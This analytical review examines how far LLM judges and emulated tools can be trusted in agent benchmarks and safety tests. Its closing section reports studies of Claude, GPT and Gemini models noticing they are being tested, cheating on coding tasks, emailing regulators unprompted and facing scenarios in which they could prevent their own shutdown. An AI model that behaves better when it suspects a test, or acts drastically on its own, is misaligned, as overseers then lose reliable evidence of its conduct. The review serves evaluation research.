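*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* reports above 90% agreement between its judges and human experts, but agreement on task success was well below that. Two experts independently labelled 50 conversations. The share on which both experts and the model judge agreed was 82.7% for goal completion and 94.7% for each kind of hallucination. These three figures average 90.7%, which may be where the reported "above 90%" comes from.

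The percentages are also puzzling, because shares of 50 conversations can only be multiples of 2%. They would fit 150 comparisons, such as one between each pair of three raters for each conversation. In that case, all three raters would have agreed on goal completion in only 74% of conversations.

The 94.7% agreement rate does little to show that the judge catches hallucinations. If they occur in 1.33% of conversations, a judge that never reported one would be right 98.7% of the time. The raters disagreed on 5.3% of cases, which is four times the reported hallucination rate, so the true rate could be several times higher if the experts flagged conversations that the judge passed. Reporting how many hallucinations the experts found, and how many of those the judge caught, would show whether this happened.

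### One model in every role

In the proxy-state evaluation, GPT-5 by default played the user, emulated the tools, tracked the state and judged the result. It was also one of the agents under test. Similarly, in Gecko, the model that plans the calls also writes the responses, keeps the record and judges success. Gecko's researchers used the same model for every role so that a stronger helper model couldn't account for the improvement.

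The same model may make the same mistake in each role. Suppose the user wants to add $100 and the only card in the system facts has expired. The agent should ask for another card but tries this one. The tool emulator overlooks the expiry date and reports success, and the tracker adds $100 to the balance. The judge also overlooks the date and, since all the records agree, passes the agent.

The scenario offers some protection because it fixes the expected final state before the conversation begins. If the balance changes when the author expected it to stay the same, the judge has a clear mismatch to find. Gecko's judge has no such reference and writes its own checklist from the task.

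*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models judging other models' answers marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company or family. The study didn't cover emulated tools, where the effect could be smaller or larger.

The PayPal benchmark ranks agents in the expected order, for instance with GPT-5 scoring higher when it reasons for longer, but this doesn't show that its judge is unbiased. A judge biased towards its own model family could still rank those settings correctly while ranking the whole family too high.

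A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Zhan and colleagues added a second smart-home simulator, and it gave the same result as the first on every case both covered. Only the physical measurements revealed the failures that both simulators missed.

### Wrong verdicts with tools that run

Working tools don't guarantee correct verdicts either. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, audited four tool-calling benchmarks that don't rely on emulated responses. Three experts spent 89 hours reading the complete records of 496 tasks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%).

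| Benchmark | Method of grading | Tasks | Disputed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | Program compares calls and final state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| τ²-bench | Checks on the database and the agent's messages | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge checks claims in the answer | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

In one τ²-bench task, the user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly adds $402 and $306 and answers $708. The evaluator fails the agent because the answer doesn't contain "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. In another task, the user wants to return two orders, but the agent hands the conversation to a human without returning anything. This leaves the database unchanged, which is the expected result, so the agent passes.

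Scores can also vary from run to run. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent on LiveMCPBench 23 times, and its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4%. The standard deviation was 5.4 points, compared with the 4.7 points expected if each task independently had a 69.4% chance of success. Some of the variation comes from the agent, and some from the judge, which writes new grading criteria for every run.

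The disputed BFCL verdicts also affect how to interpret Gecko's test, which treated BFCL's labels as correct. If a fifth of those labels were wrong, a perfect judge would match only 80% of them. At GPT-4o's usual success rate, Gecko's judge matched about 93% with real tools and 90% with emulated ones. Either the labels in Gecko's sample were more accurate or the judge makes some of the same mistakes as the evaluator. The two projects used different BFCL versions and agents, so both are possible.

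Vaghasiya and colleagues propose using a program to check facts about the final state and a model judge only for qualities such as clear communication. Their benchmark, Tool-Veritas, works this way, and its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%). In the other 19, it failed an agent that the experts would have passed. Tool-Veritas did better than the four audited benchmarks, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the tasks and agents differ and the researchers designed Tool-Veritas themselves.

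## Emulated tools in agent safety tests: are the failures real?

In a safety test, the agent gets a request that could go wrong, such as clearing out a folder that also holds something valuable. An emulator simulates the tools, and a judge, usually another language model, reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent caused harm, rather than whether it completed its task.

### When a reported failure counts

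A reported failure is evidence against the agent only if the specified tool could have returned the emulated responses in some consistent state. The agent's action must also have been harmful given those responses, and the judge must have interpreted the trajectory correctly.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the 2019 backup from a folder that also holds newer ones. According to the specification, the tool deletes only what is at the path in the call, so both responses below are impossible.

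| Agent's call | Emulated response | Likely verdict | What the real tool would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the 2019 backup | "Deleted. 214 linked payroll files also removed." | Harm | Deleted one file, as the user asked |
| Delete the whole backup folder | "Deleted the 2019 backup. Newer backups kept." | No harm | Deleted every backup |

In the first row, the emulator reports a loss that this tool can't cause, and the agent is blamed for it. In the second, the emulator describes what the agent should have done, which hides a serious mistake. A judge could catch both errors by comparing the call with the specification, but not if it relies on the emulator's responses.

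A person who reviews the reported failures can find the first kind of error but not the second, because the judge doesn't report those cases.

An emulator can return a response that is possible but differs from what the real tool would have returned. This is often good enough for safety tests. If the emulator invents a folder of irreplaceable files, for example, some user may well have a folder like it. But if the emulator fills every folder with irreplaceable files, the test shows only that the agent can do harm, not how often it would.

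### ToolEmu and the meaning of 68.8%

Ruan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 with ToolEmu. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, describes ToolEmu. It used GPT-4 to emulate 311 tools in 144 test cases. An evaluation took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox. Even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. People confirmed 68.8% of the identified failures as real risks.

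The remaining 31.2% is the share of flagged failures that people did not confirm. Li and colleagues call it a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of safe runs that a test flags, and the two can differ a lot. In an invented example where 24% of runs are harmful, a test that flags 70% of the harmful runs and 10% of the safe ones has a false positive rate of 10%, yet the share of its flagged runs that are harmful is almost exactly 68.8%.

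| Runs that are really harmful | Runs flagged | Flagged runs that are really harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 24.4% | 69% |
| 5% | 13.0% | 27% |
| 1% | 10.6% | 7% |

The false positive rate is 10% in every row, but as agents get safer, false alarms make up a larger share of the reported failures, even if the emulator and the judge stay just as good. A confirmation rate measured on the agents of 2024 therefore doesn't apply to safer ones. It also doesn't measure how many real failures the test missed.

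Missed failures may be the larger problem. Li and colleagues report that benchmarks with more realistic environments consistently find more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones that test similar risks. OpenAgentSafety, for example, runs real tools in isolated containers and found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of the tasks where such behaviour was possible. An emulator that understates the consequences of bad tool calls could produce such a gap, but differences in tasks and agents could also produce it. Running the same tasks with real and emulated tools would separate these explanations.

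Safety tests also give conflicting results when no emulator is involved. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks, none of which they class as emulated, and found almost no agreement on which models were safest (0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1).

### Runtime information from the real machine

An emulator that has only documentation has to guess what is on the user's computer. Lin and Milani Fard (2025), in *A Context-Aware LLM-Based Action Safety Evaluator for Automation Agents*, argue that this can cause false alerts. In their example, a user asks an agent to terminate the five processes that use the most processor time. The agent lists the processes with the command `ps` and stops them with `kill`. ToolEmu's emulator returns made-up processes with random numbers.

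If the made-up list includes a database that the real one lacks, the judge may report harm that couldn't occur on that computer. If it omits a database that the real list includes, the judge may miss real harm.

Lin and Milani Fard want to check an agent's actions before they run on a user's machine, so they propose a "semi-emulator" that mixes real and emulated results:

1. A language model classifies each action as read-only or not.
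2. The read-only actions at the start of the task run on the real machine.
3. From the first action that could change something, an emulator adapted from ToolEmu takes over, with the real results in its prompt.
4. Another model describes the risks: what the user left unspecified, what could go wrong and which actions could cause it.
5. An evaluator reads this description and the trajectory, then gives a score from 0 (likely severe risk) to 3 (certainly no risk). Scores of 0 and 1 count as unsafe.

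The switch in the third step has to be permanent. After an emulated `kill`, the process is still running on the real machine, so a real `ps` would list it and contradict the emulated output.

The design assumes that read-only actions are safe. Lin and Milani Fard acknowledge that this isn't always true, since such actions can expose passwords or help an attacker prepare. The classifier is also a language model, and if it mistakes a destructive command for a read-only one, the safety check will cause damage.

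They tested the evaluator on 162 cases from R-Judge, a collection of recorded agent interactions. They print the fraction of errors beside each accuracy, so the table gives the fraction of correct verdicts instead.

| Risk description | Evaluator | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3.5 | 89 | 54.9% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 112 | 69.1% |
| Written by GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 119 | 73.5% |
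| Supplied with R-Judge | GPT-3.5 | 122 | 75.3% |
| Supplied with R-Judge | GPT-4 | 127 | 78.4% |

Describing the risk before the verdict clearly helped. In R-Judge, GPT-4's descriptions led to only three fewer correct verdicts than human-written ones. They led to only seven more than GPT-3.5's descriptions, a difference that may be due to chance.

None of these results tests whether runtime information helps, though the paper's abstract reports that feedback from read-only actions can improve the risk descriptions. The risk description generator and the evaluator could not take in results from a real machine, and R-Judge's trajectories were already complete. As future work, Lin and Milani Fard list building cases with a real machine behind them and comparing verdicts with and without its data. The argument for runtime information is sound, and MIRAGE's results with real source code support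 the general idea, but this paper doesn't measure the benefit for safety verdicts.

### What people checked in HAICOSYSTEM

*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) had people check both the emulated tools and the judge. Its 132 scenarios cover seven fields, including healthcare and finance. GPT-4o emulated the tools, judged the results and played the user, who was malicious in some scenarios and well-meaning in others. Across 12 models, the judge found some kind of safety risk in 62% of episodes.

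The tools include those from ToolEmu and 99 new ones. The emulator also gets instructions for each scenario, for example about what a dataset contains, so it has less to invent. Only the judge gets a checklist of safe and risky outcomes.

Annotators with computer science backgrounds reviewed 100 randomly chosen episodes. They found 94% were free of critical errors in the emulated tools and 92% had a believable user. A user counted as believable if their behaviour fitted the scenario, even if a malicious request sounded unnatural.

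The 94% error-free rate has a 95% Wilson interval of 88% to 97%. Rating whole episodes is more demanding than rating single responses, but the annotators were told to ignore minor errors. Some episodes also had no tools that could fail, because at least 39 of the 132 scenarios give the agent no tool access. If the sample contained these scenarios in proportion, the six faulty episodes came from about 70 with tools, and about 91% of those 70 were error-free.

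The annotators' instructions contain an error. Their example of correct behaviour is that the command `ls -h` "should show the hidden files", but on a real Linux system `-a` shows hidden files and `-h` changes how file sizes appear. An annotator who followed the example would have accepted a wrong response. Computer scientists are also better able to check a file listing than the output of a hospital's records system, which is another of the emulated tools.

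The annotators also scored the agent's risks, using the same instructions as the judge. The table shows how often the judge's verdict matched theirs, and how well two annotators agreed, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Kind of risk | Judge's accuracy | Kappa between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes on the scenario's checklist | 87% | 0.66 |
| System and operational | 85% | 0.41 |
| Content | 88% | 0.65 |
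| Societal | 92% | 0.63 |
| Legal and rights-related | 88% | 0.67 |
| Any of these | 91% | – |

Both figures are lowest for system and operational risks, the category that covers unsafe use of tools. The kappas appear to be based on only 30 episodes. The published significance levels are consistent with 30 pairs of ratings, and the accuracies are all multiples of 1/130, which suggests that two people rated 30 episodes and one person rated the other 70. Zhou and colleagues give no agreement figure for the tool errors, so the 94% may depend on who rated them.

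They also don't report how many of the six faulty episodes the judge had flagged as risky. At the overall rate of 62%, the judge would have flagged about 62 of the 100. In the worst case, those would include all six, and about 10% of the reported failures would involve a critical tool error. That would still be far below ToolEmu's 31.2%, but the ToolEmu figure also includes failures that people rejected for other reasons.

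One published episode shows how much a test result can depend on the emulator and the judge, even when the tools behave plausibly. A user asks the agent to post tweets from a text file. The emulator makes up the file's contents, including the tweet "Why do people have to be so stupid?" The agent offers the user a chance to review the tweets, the user declines, and the agent posts them all. The judge scores this −8 on a scale from 0 to −10, which its instructions class as a likely moderate risk. If the emulator had written only cheerful tweets, the same conduct would probably have passed. It is also debatable whether the conduct was harmful at all, since the user turned down the review.

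In the other episode, an agent has to remove prejudicial material from evidence before a jury gets it. It first sends the evidence with a political opinion left in, then sends a redacted version. Finally, it gives the full original text to the user, who wants it in order to reach a fair judgment. The judge flags the early mistake, but when it scores the user's success, it wrongly states that the agent never provided the content directly. A verdict of "risky" can therefore be right even when the judge has misread part of the trajectory.

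Zhou and colleagues also tested whether using GPT-4o in several roles had biased the results. They replaced it with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge or as user, but not as emulator. The results are oddly uniform. Ten of the 12 models have the same risk rate under both judges to two decimal places. For the two models tested with both changes, replacing the user gave exactly the same rates as replacing the judge.

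### When the agent notices

An implausible response can also spoil a safety test by revealing to the agent that it is being tested. An agent that suspects this may behave better than it otherwise would, and so pass. Or it might take a risk that it would avoid with real tools, because it assumes nothing is at stake.

Most of the evidence comes from Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Given a short description of a scenario, a model called the auditor writes the user's messages and makes up both the tools and their results. A separate judge scores the transcript.

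Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clues that can make a model suspect it is being tested. Some belong to the scenario, such as giving the agent unusual authority, and removing them would change what is being tested. Others, such as inconsistent tool responses, come from the environment and can be avoided. To reduce the avoidable clues, the developers added a model that sends unrealistic auditor actions back for a rewrite, and they revised the scenario descriptions by hand. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested, with a median drop of 47.3%. The rewriting step alone reduced it by 37.2%, and the revised scenarios alone by 21.7%.

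A model can also notice a test without mentioning it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore had a model judge compare each audit with a real transcript and pick the real one. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit, and 50% would mean that it can't tell the two apart. In 50 coding audits, the rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

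Better material didn't make the tool results more consistent. When the judge correctly identified an audit, it cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often after the change. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the auditor had more trouble keeping track of the richer environments. The improvement was in other areas, such as fewer complaints that the transcript looked too clean.

#### Does suspicion come from the tools?

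The scenario may cause much of the suspicion. In an audit where the agent could prevent its own shutdown, the realism win rate stayed near 0% even with real prompts and code. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the real prompts and code raised it only to 19.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* likewise found that more natural user messages didn't make whole audits harder to identify, because harmful scenarios and unnatural conversations still made them recognizable.

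The best evidence that the environment matters too comes from Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They started each audit with the first message from one of 50 real coding sessions, then compared the audit with that session. Both had the same task, so the task couldn't give the audit away. Even so, the best single method had a realism win rate below 20% on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Something else in the emulated sessions was therefore recognisable, but the result doesn't show whether it was the tool outputs or the auditor's messages.

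#### Does suspicion change behaviour?

Making audits more realistic has not consistently changed how agents behave. With Anthropic's changes, most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, apparently because they missed opportunities that were now less obvious. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tasks.

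Ahlqvist and colleagues tried a method that uses more compute. For each turn, the auditor writes four versions of its next action and revises each one twice, using criticism from a copy of the model under test. That copy also picks the version that looks most like real use. The last column shows how the judges' score for concerning behaviour changed.

| Model under test | Realism win rate before | After | Concerning behaviour |
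|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The three increases would be expected if models had been behaving well because they suspected a test. But the method also made the scenarios longer, subtler and more gradual. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests, then went along with similar harm when it was part of routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. The change in requests could therefore explain the model's increase even if its suspicion had stayed the same.

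The fall for GPT-5.5 has a similar explanation. Much of its concerning behaviour had been drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, when it found documented wrongdoing and could not reach a responsible person. The more realistic audits never put it in that position.

In another comparison, Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing for longer audits that explored several branches. The worst branch of each showed more concerning behaviour than the refined audits did, even though it was much less realistic. Picking the worst of several branches raises the score by design, but the result still shows that current models can misbehave even in unrealistic audits.

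The human checks behind these findings are limited. Ahlqvist and colleagues annotated 65 transcripts by hand to choose judges for detecting remarks about being tested. At least one judge had already flagged each of the 65, so this sample can't show how many such remarks all the judges missed. Model judges also scored realism and concerning behaviour, but nobody validated these judges against human ratings, and no person rated the tool outputs.

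None of these studies changes only the tool outputs. A direct test would insert a single impossible response, such as a deleted file that reappears, into a trajectory and compare what the agent does next with and without it. Repeating this across many trajectories would show how often agents notice such errors and whether noticing makes them more careful.
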